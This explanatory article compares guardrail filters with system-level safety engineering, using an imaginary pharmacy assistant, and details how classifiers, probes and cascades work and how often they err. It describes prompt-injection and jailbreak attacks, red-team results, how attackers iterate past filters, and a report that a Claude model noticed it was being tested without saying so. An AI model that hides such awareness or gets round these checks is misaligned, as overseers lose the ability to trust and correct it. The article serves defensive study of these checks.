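# Guardrail filters and system-level safety engineering in deployed AI products

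## What filters and safety engineering each do

A guardrail filter is software outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs or outputs against a policy. The policy may be a written list of forbidden subjects or a rule the filter has learned from examples. When content seems to break the policy, the filter can block it, change it or flag it as a possible violation. The product may then stop flagged content or let it through.

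System-level safety engineering is a wider and older practice than filtering. Engineers design the whole product, including its software, permissions, people and procedures, so that foreseeable failures do not cause harm. A filter can be one part of the design. The two practices come from different trades. People who build filters start from the text they want to keep out, while safety engineers work backwards from the outcomes they want to prevent.

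Writers use the word "guardrail" loosely. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) counts training the model itself as a guardrail method. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models Requires Systematic Design* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail more narrowly, as an algorithm that takes a model's input or output and determines whether and how to act on it to reduce a risk. Guardrail filters are guardrails in this narrower sense. An input filter checks the user's prompt, and an output filter checks the model's reply. An exchange classifier evaluates the prompt and reply together, which helps when the reply can't be judged alone, as with "yes, two at once is fine".

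### The model and the product around it

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output. Most of today's chatbots use large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text. The public rarely uses a model directly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components for practical use. Their example is a chatbot that a company makes by combining a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface. The provider is the company that supplies the model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or service.

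Suppose an online pharmacy has an assistant on its website that answers questions about medicines, reads customers' e-mails, opens order records and can issue refunds. The assistant handles 100,000 exchanges a day, each made up of a customer's message and a reply. The pharmacy pays a provider for access to the underlying model and has built the rest of the product around it.

A customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. An input filter checks her question. The product's software then puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains the pharmacy's standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The software also retrieves relevant documents, such as the leaflet for her tablets, and adds them to what the model reads. If the model needs her order history, it calls a tool, which is ordinary software that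 the model can trigger. One tool opens order records and another pays refunds. An output filter checks the reply before she sees it, and logs record the whole exchange, including any tool use. Pharmacists take over difficult cases, support workers deal with complaints, and engineers read the logs.

The pharmacy is imaginary, but several companies already offer some of its services. The Canadian retailer Loblaw launched a health chatbot in September 2026 and says the chatbot processed more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to The Canadian Press' *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). Customers of Loblaw's pharmacy chain can link their prescription records to it. In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctors review every refill order in the first phase of that programme, but the company expects to move soon to fully automated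 refills, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Kinney Drugs, a pharmacy chain in Vermont and New York, switched refill calls to an AI assistant in the summer of 2026. *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency* (Alfred, 2026) reports problems described by nearly a dozen customers. One could not make out which drug the assistant was naming, assumed she had run out, and approved the refill. She ended up with four bottles of a medication she takes twice a week. These customers' accounts do not establish how common such errors were, but none of them involves the sort of language a content filter looks for.

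The pharmacy's assistant can pay refunds, which makes it an agent, an AI model that acts through tools. That changes what an attacker can gain from it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, and the attacker is usually the person typing. In a prompt injection, the model reads material such as an e-mail or a web page and wrongly treats text in it as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the employer's screening system will approve it. David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. The pharmacy's assistant reads e-mail from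 anyone who has the address, so any of them could attempt a prompt injection.

### Filters began as content moderation

Guardrail filters developed from the tools that publishers and social networks used to sort readers' comments. One of the most influential was Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A publisher's software sent it a comment and got back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", or roughly, rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. Online abuse had surged by then, and a German law of the same year pushed platforms towards automation by requiring them to remove clearly illegal content. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak.

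Language-model developers also adopted Perspective. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data and 61 used it to evaluate models. Developers also used existing moderation services to filter what went into and came out of their models. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) traces this early filtering to Perspective and a similar service from OpenAI. Both services sort text into fixed categories, and neither was well suited to long conversations with chatbots. According to *BELLS* (2024), a framework for testing such safeguards, most systems still looked for unauthorised content in user inputs or model outputs.

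Guardrails are now more varied. *guardscope* (2026), a study of the checks that run while an agent works, lists several kinds. Some are dedicated models that classify prompts and replies, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Toolkits such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let a developer arrange a sequence of checks around each call to the model. A few newer designs, such as GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, check an agent's actions as well as its text.

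One old habit that remains is judging text without its context, which matters a good deal to a pharmacy. Perspective scored a sentence or short text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Hartmann and colleagues connect this to moderation tools penalising people for reclaiming slurs once aimed at them and missing hateful remarks that take background knowledge to recognise. Medical advice depends even more on context. "Take another one tonight" may be good advice or a serious mistake, depending on the drug and the patient. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

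### Why product teams reach for filters first

Teams rely on filters largely because they are convenient. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski describe engineers who work under time pressure with a powerful general-purpose model that they cannot make perfectly safe. These engineers can add or update a filter without retraining the model, and can use one set of filters for many purposes. As a result, the three write, teams often treat filters as the main safeguard when they should be a backup. All three work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI compliance services and so stands to gain from that conclusion. But their account of why filters appeal to engineers is not controversial. Ramnauth and colleagues, who are academic roboticists, also say that external filters are appealing because they are modular and easy to update.

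Dong and colleagues add that retraining is expensive, and that the provider of a closed model does not let outsiders do it at all. This applies to most deployers, including the pharmacy, which cannot alter the model but can filter the model's inputs and outputs without the provider's help. If a regulator restricts a medicine, the pharmacy can change its filter policy the same day.

Sharing one filter among several products saves work but can cause problems later. The pharmacy might reuse the assistant's filter in a tool for its own pharmacists, where it could block the discussions of fatal doses that their job requires. Dong and colleagues make the same point about crime prevention, where a system that avoids words such as "guns" would be useless. Some harms also aren't covered by any filter category. Burt and colleagues mention plausible but inaccurate medical guidance and the disclosure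 of one user's information to another.

### Safety engineering began with machines

Rigorous safety engineering mostly dates from after the Second World War, and different industries developed it separately. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT and a leading figure in the field, recounts this history in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). Aircraft makers identified hazards, traced them to components and gave each component a reliability target. After an accident they changed the design, which worked well because aircraft designs evolve slowly. Chemical companies took up safety engineering through their insurers, and often added protective devices to plants that were already designed.

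The nuclear industry relied on defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. An accident in a plant designed this way requires a disturbance to the process and the failure of both the protection system and the physical barriers. The calculated chance of this is very low, but only if the failures are independent. Leveson notes that replacing physical devices with software undermines that assumption. AI developers have since adopted both the strategy and the term. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they now combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release.

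System safety, the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole design, came out of American missile programmes. The US Air Force had usually blamed its aircraft accidents on pilots, but missiles had no pilots. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet of 71 missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos. In one silo, the elevator's designers had planned its counterweights for raising a fuelled missile but had not considered that the crew would have to lower it, still fuelled, after a test. On the first attempt to do so, the drive mechanism failed in the last five feet and the missile dropped. Medical-device makers had a similar shock in the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. It relied on software for protection that earlier models had provided in hardware.

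The terms that safety engineers use come from this history. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a loss as the loss of anything that stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose, such as a life, money or confidential information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must maintain to prevent a hazard, and an analyst can usually write it by negating the hazard. For the pharmacy, one loss is the poisoning of a customer. A corresponding hazard is that a customer holds dosing advice above the safe limit for that person, and the constraint is that customers must never receive such advice. The constraint does not mention a filter, because Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution so early, when a better one may exist.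 The pharmacy might, for instance, have the assistant show the dosing section of the official leaflet word for word.

In this tradition, safety is a property of the whole system. Leveson (2013) argues in *An Introduction to System Safety* that an engineer can measure how reliable a valve is, but that calling it "safe" is meaningless without knowing what surrounds it. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Every component had worked as specified, and a filter can likewise meet its specification inside a product that harms people.

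Leveson also holds that engineers should build safety in from the start, because early in a design they make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety. Protection added to a finished design usually costs more and works less well. This argument applies only in part to guardrail filters, because the pharmacy receives the model finished and can't make early decisions about it. An outside layer isn't a sign of bad engineering either. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that roboticists put external safety layers around even high-performing controllers, because the world is unpredictable and sensors are imperfect. But Leveson's argument does apply to the pharmacy's own early decisions, such as letting one assistant both read strangers' e-mail and pay refunds.

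### Five ways the pharmacy assistant could do harm

| What happens | Would the text of the reply show it? |
|---|---|
| A customer in despair writes about taking an overdose, and the reply encourages it. | Yes |
| The reply gives a wrong dose in a calm and plausible sentence. | Only to a reader who knows the right dose for that customer |
| The assistant opens the wrong order record and tells one customer about another's prescription. | No; the same words would be correct if the other customer had asked |
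| A stranger's e-mail contains a prompt injection, and the assistant pays a refund that the pharmacy does not owe. | No; the money leaves through a tool, and the reply may be a polite acknowledgement |
| A customer reports a bad reaction at night. The reply gives the right emergency advice and promises a pharmacist's call, but the request goes into a queue that nobody reads until morning. | No; the failure is in the staffing |

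Filters developed for content moderation are well suited to catching the encouragement of an overdose, since self-harm is a standard category in commercial moderation services. The wrong dose is harder to catch, because a filter would need medical knowledge and perhaps the customer's record. With the misdirected prescription, a filter for personal data could detect a name and a medicine in the reply, but every correct answer about an order would contain them too. The refund requires a control on the payment itself. Blocking the reply to the customer waiting for a call would make matters worse, since the advice in it was right.

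## How a filter reaches a verdict

Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant that she has a full bottle of painkillers and asks how many would be too many. She may be worried about an accident, or she may be thinking of suicide. The pharmacy's software passes her message to the input filter before the model reads it.

### From a message to an action

The filter gives the message a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher for content more likely to break the policy. Many filters produce a separate score for each category, such as self-harm or violence. The software then compares the score with a threshold. If a message scores 0.62 for self-harm, the software flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The score can be read as a probability, meaning that 62 percent of messages scoring 0.62 break the policy, only if the developers have checked the scores against real frequencies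 and adjusted them to match.

Developers often choose a threshold by deciding how much ordinary traffic they are willing to flag. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set several of their filters to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. At that rate, a filter would stop about 100 of the pharmacy's 100,000 daily exchanges.

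Developers decide separately what the software does with a flagged message. It can block the message and show a fixed refusal. It can rewrite a reply, such as by removing personal details or adding a crisis line number. It can also hand the conversation to a person, or let it continue and log the flag. The action can depend on the score. The pharmacy could log anything above 0.3, call a pharmacist above 0.6 and block above 0.9. The customer with the painkillers would then reach a pharmacist, which is probably better for her than a refusal.

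Large providers combine automatic and human enforcement in similar ways. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions and reviews, and staff who audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

If the message passes, the model starts to write, and an output filter or exchange classifier checks the reply. Some of these filters wait for the full reply, which delays the answer. Others score the text as the model produces it and stop the reply when the score crosses the threshold. These streaming filters let the customer start reading at once, but she may already have read part of a reply when the filter stops it.

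### What different filters read, and what they cost

| Filter | What it reads | Cost and speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Words and phrases on a list | Almost free and immediate | Misses paraphrases and flags innocent uses |
| Trained classifier | The prompt, the reply or both | A separate model must run for each check | Depends on the examples in its training data |
| Language model with a written policy | The same text, along with the policy | Usually the most expensive, because the model is large | Slow, and sensitive to how the policy is worded |
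| Probe | The main model's internal activity | Almost free and immediate | Only someone with access to the model's internals can build one |

Keyword rules are still useful for text with a fixed form, such as a card number or the name of a banned product, but they are less useful when the verdict depends on meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built simple detectors from individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model. These detectors generally found harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

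Most production systems use trained classifiers, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026). Open examples include WildGuard, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Microsoft's commercial Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard screen for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The paper cites tests in which some attacks evaded commercial systems, including these two, up to 100 percent of the time.

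These classifiers also add delay. A customer waits for the prompt filter, then the model, then the reply filter, and for network transfers if the filters run elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, depending on the guard model. Developers can make a guard model faster by shrinking it. One team shrank a guard model from 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, to 67 million, but lost some safety.

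A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training. The deployer writes the policy in ordinary language and asks the model whether an exchange breaks it, so changing the policy only requires editing the text. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, and that more powerful models will therefore catch subtler problems. Benchmark results collected by Khatri and colleagues give this modest support. On BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers labelled for harm, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 86.1, against 84.4 for WildGuard and 89.9 for BeaverDam, two far smaller specialised classifiers. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items that the filter catches. GPT-4 is an old model, and the comparison does not show how a current one would do.

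Using a second large model to check every exchange is expensive, but a provider can have the main model assess its own conversation instead. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction to assess the conversation, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. The cost is low because the computer still holds the intermediate results from processing the conversation, so the model only has to read the instruction and write a few words.

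On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger filter had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The stronger filter was also a language model with a prompt, so these figures measure agreement between two AI systems and would not reflect harm that both missed. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 and found large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. Because self-assessment happens after the reply, it can find misuse and direct reviewers to it, but an output filter is still needed to stop a harmful reply.

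Probes avoid most of the extra computation by reusing the language model's intermediate results. As the model processes text, it represents these results as long lists of numbers called activations, which a probe, a small classifier, takes as input. Khatri and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The probe had 12.6 million parameters and ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate. Because the two run at the same time, the probe added practically no delay.

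The probe scored 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0, a safety benchmark on which WildGuard scored 81.9 and Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3. It scored 99.1 on WildJailbreak, but Khatri and colleagues left out that dataset's jailbreak prompts and tested only plainly worded requests, so the score does not show that the probe resists attack. They also tested only one model, and a probe fitted to one model's activations has to be retrained for the next. The pharmacy could build a probe only if its provider gave it access to the activations, and providers of closed models generally do not offer that access.

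### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of filters that it uses on its own models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system, which dates from January 2025. It was designed to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Universal jailbreaks are especially worrying in this subject because a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to make a weapon.

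The system starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that define what is forbidden and allowed. In an example about chemical weapons, the rules forbid scaling up the production of restricted chemicals but allow listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed categories, the filter learns to refuse too much.

Sharma and colleagues then used language models to write the training examples. They used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests to write questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, applied known jailbreaks to them, and used a model to generate further attacks. They also added a large pool of harmless material from contractors. When a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

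Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier scored the prompt. The output classifier estimated, at every token of the reply, how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, given the words so far. If the estimate passed the threshold, the system stopped the reply. The team had first tried general models with a written policy, but chose dedicated classifiers because these used less computation and let them correct specific weaknesses.

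In automated tests using kinds of jailbreaks left out of training, a model refused more than 95 percent of attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

Anthropic had earlier invited 405 people to attack a stricter prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One apparent success was caused by a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. These results do not describe the later version, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, because the prototype refused far more requests.

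### Reading the reply together with its prompt

Further testing at Anthropic exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, since either text could look harmless when read without the other. Attacks that exploited this gap also tended to make the model less capable, though by very different amounts. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under the other. The variation worried them because it suggested that attackers could find a method that weakened the model less.

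An exchange classifier scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in small batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. Switching to this classifier made attacks harder but increased the compute needed for filtering by half, because a larger model had to check the output.

To reduce compute, the team arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first is lightweight and reads everything, sending suspicious exchanges to a second that is more accurate but uses more compute. The first classifier can tolerate many false positives because its flags lead to a second check, not a refusal. OpenAI had used a similar design in 2025, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower one examined them.

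In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the second-stage classifier and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Relative to running the second-stage classifier on all traffic, the cascade therefore used about 33 percent as much compute on the first stage and 10 percent on the second. The first stage accounted for some 77 percent of the cascade's compute, which made it the obvious part to replace.

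### How the probe works

The January 2026 system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which does little more than multiply and add. At each token it calculates

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the exchange, and $\psi_t$ is the list of the main model's activations at that position, taken from all its layers, or successive stages of computation. In training, the probe learns a constant, $b$, and a list of weights, $W$, that is the same length as $\psi_t$. To compute $W^\top \psi_t$, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding $b$ gives the logit $z_t$, which can be any number, positive or negative. The function $\sigma$ converts the logit into $p_t$, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the exchange is harmful, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718.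 A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5.

A probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading 46 layers, with 4,096 activations in each, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless text, so the researchers train the probe on an average over the most recent tokens:

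$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

$M$ is the number of tokens in the average, $k$ counts backwards from the current one, and $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed logit. The team used 16 tokens. If fifteen of them have a logit of −2 and one jumps to 8, the average is about −1.4, so the jump alone does not make the text look harmful. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because it then only has to store one number.

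Training a streaming filter raises another problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every point in it. Take two exchanges that open with the same harmless sentences, after which one turns to weapons and the other does not. Ordinary training would tell the probe that the shared opening was harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push its estimate for the opening towards 0.5. The researchers avoid this by giving most of the weight to the places where the probe's logit is highest:

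$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. $T$ is the number of tokens in the exchange, and $y$ is its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the probe's estimate $p$ moves away from the label. It equals $-\log p$ for a harmful exchange and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one. The weight $w_t$ is the share of attention that position $t$ receives, and the denominator sums the numerator over every position $t'$ so that the shares total 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread, with lower values concentrating it on the highest logits. The team set it to 1.

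If the smoothed logits at three points in an exchange are −3, −3 and 3, the last point gets 99.5 percent of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe is barely penalized for correctly treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm at the end, so the penalty is large. A large penalty suits a streaming filter, because one false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

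The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges that people had written to extract information about weapons. They trained probes with and without each change, and the version with both smoothing and weighting let the fewest attacks through. Reading every layer also helped. The best probe missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

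In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the software calls the Haiku classifier and combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The software compares $z_{\text{final}}$ with a second threshold to decide whether to refuse. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, their weighted scores are 1.1 and −1.35, which add up to −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the reply would continue even though the probe's score was positive. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do.

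### How the new system compared with the old

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four systems in turn: its own version of the 2025 design, the single exchange classifier, the first cascade, and the final system with the probe. Each tester looked for one strategy that worked on eight questions about weapons. Language models graded the answers against lists of key details, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

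| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Filtering cost, relative to the 2025 design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
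| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe saves a lot of computation. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, it passed only about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the more computationally intensive classifier. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent is far below the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, but closer to the 0.073 percent refused by Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design. The cascade without the probe refused less than the final system.

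There is less evidence on security. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 queries. If the two systems were equally secure and each query was an independent attempt, testers would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The campaigns also differed. The four systems guarded three different Claude models, and before the third campaign Anthropic replaced half of the questions, changed the rewards and began giving testers sample questions to practise on.

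No tester found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Testers in the first cascade's paid campaign also found none, but expert testers outside the campaign later found universal jailbreaks for it with considerable effort and automated tools. One round of testing that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic has since automated more of this testing. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme combined.

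Anthropic designed the study and ran it on its own product, and all the attack results concern weapons. They provide little evidence of how well the same design would catch encouragement of self-harm, where the line between help and harm depends more on tone and circumstances. Filters also provide no protection when they are off, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

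### Monitors that put internal activity into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Anthropic's researchers have also been developing tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language, so that a reviewer can notice a problem nobody thought to train a probe for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such method. It uses two copies of the model. One is trained to turn activations into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which pushes the description to include the information that matters.

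This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had registered that it was probably being tested but did not mention this in its text. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

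Such tools are becoming more important because a model's written reasoning may reveal less of how it reaches an answer. Many models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and a filter can read those steps. But Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey said in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence.

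## How often filters err, alone and in combination

A filter can flag acceptable content, which is a false positive, or pass forbidden content, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable content that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of forbidden content that it passes. Someone reviewing a flag needs to know the filter's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all content that is forbidden.

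### What a flag is worth

Suppose 10 of the pharmacy's 100,000 daily exchanges are harmful, and its filter catches 90 percent of them, or nine. The number of false alarms depends on how often the filter flags the other 99,990.

| | False positive rate of 0.5% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 500 | about 50 |
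| Precision | 9 of 509, or 1.8% | 9 of 59, or 15% |

At the higher rate, staff who read every flag would find one real problem in about every 57 flags. Even at the lower rate, more than five flags in six would be wrong. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only nine harmless exchanges a day, or about one in 11,000.

The general formula is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

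where $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ is the share of harmful content that the filter catches and $f$ is the false positive rate. A test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges has a base rate of 50 percent. On that set, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.5 percent would flag 900 of the harmful exchanges and 5 of the harmless ones, giving a precision of 99.4 percent. At the pharmacy, the same filter has a precision of 1.8 percent. If a group of users attacked the assistant and harmful exchanges rose to 1,000 a day, the figure would climb to about 65 percent.

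Missed harm is hard to count. The filter misses one harmful exchange a day, among about 99,500 that it doesn't flag. Staff who read 1,000 of those at random every day would find a miss about once in 100 days. A better way for the pharmacy to estimate its false negative rate is to run the filter on harmful examples it has collected or written, but the estimate is only useful if the examples resemble what people send.

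### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold makes a filter catch more harm and flag more harmless content. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) report this trade-off in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for three toxicity classifiers they trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each classifier at two thresholds on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for hate speech detection. One threshold balanced the two kinds of error, and the other was low enough to catch every harmful record. The two thresholds were the same for the Llama classifier.

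| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful records flagged, of 100 | Harmless records flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

At the lower threshold, BERT's precision fell from 93 to 63 percent on a test set in which half the records were harmful. In the pharmacy's traffic, where harmful exchanges are much rarer, the lower threshold would raise BERT's false flags from about 6,000 to about 59,000 a day and catch only one or two more harmful exchanges. Even Llama's 3 percent false-positive rate would mean 3,000 false flags a day.

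These figures also somewhat overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same 200 records on which they reported the results. The test was harder than usual in one respect, though, because the classifiers were trained on a different dataset, AEGIS 2.0, and not on ToxiGen. Llama had a perfect score on the small test, but when the researchers ran the classifiers on 10,000 harmful ToxiGen records, all three gave some of them scores of 0.07 or less, far below any of the thresholds. An error that a filter makes on one in a thousand harmful examples will usually not appear in a test with only 100 of them.

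### Over-blocking on real traffic

Over-blocking, the refusal of acceptable requests, is easier to study than missed harm because a company can inspect what its filter refused. At the pharmacy, the increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points from Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would mean about 380 more a day, and the 2026 system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean about 50. These percentages are better read as rough upper limits on the share of harmless requests refused than as measured false positive rates, since some of the refused requests may really have been about weapons.

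Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 2026 figure from a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic but its decisions have no effect on users. This is a safe way to measure refusals before launch, but it cannot capture how people react to them, such as by rewording an innocent question until it passes.

Refusal rates also change with the traffic. Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers and its exchange classifier each refused 0.1 percent of the WildChat conversations, but on the company's own traffic the separate classifiers refused nearly twice as much. To know how often a filter will refuse its customers, a deployer has to measure the rate on those customers' messages.

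An average can also hide which customers the errors affect. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its Haiku classifier did, and a pharmacy's customers ask about drug chemistry and fatal doses more than most chatbot users do. An average can hide differences between languages too. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of harmful exchanges in English and 45 percent in other languages. If nine-tenths of the harmful exchanges are in English, the filter still catches 90 percent overall, and the pharmacy will not notice the weakness unless it measures each language separately.

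### Attackers look for the misses

A filter with a false negative rate of 10 percent missed 10 percent of the harmful messages in a particular test. The rate is much less useful for predicting whether the filter will stop an attacker, who can keep trying until something passes. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. If the chance were 1 percent per attempt, reaching the same 90 percent would take about 230 attempts.

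Real attempts are not independent. A filter will usually give the same verdict if the same message is sent again, but an attacker can learn from each refusal and change the next message. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also reuse it and share it with others. The filter will usually miss that wording every time, however well it does on other messages.

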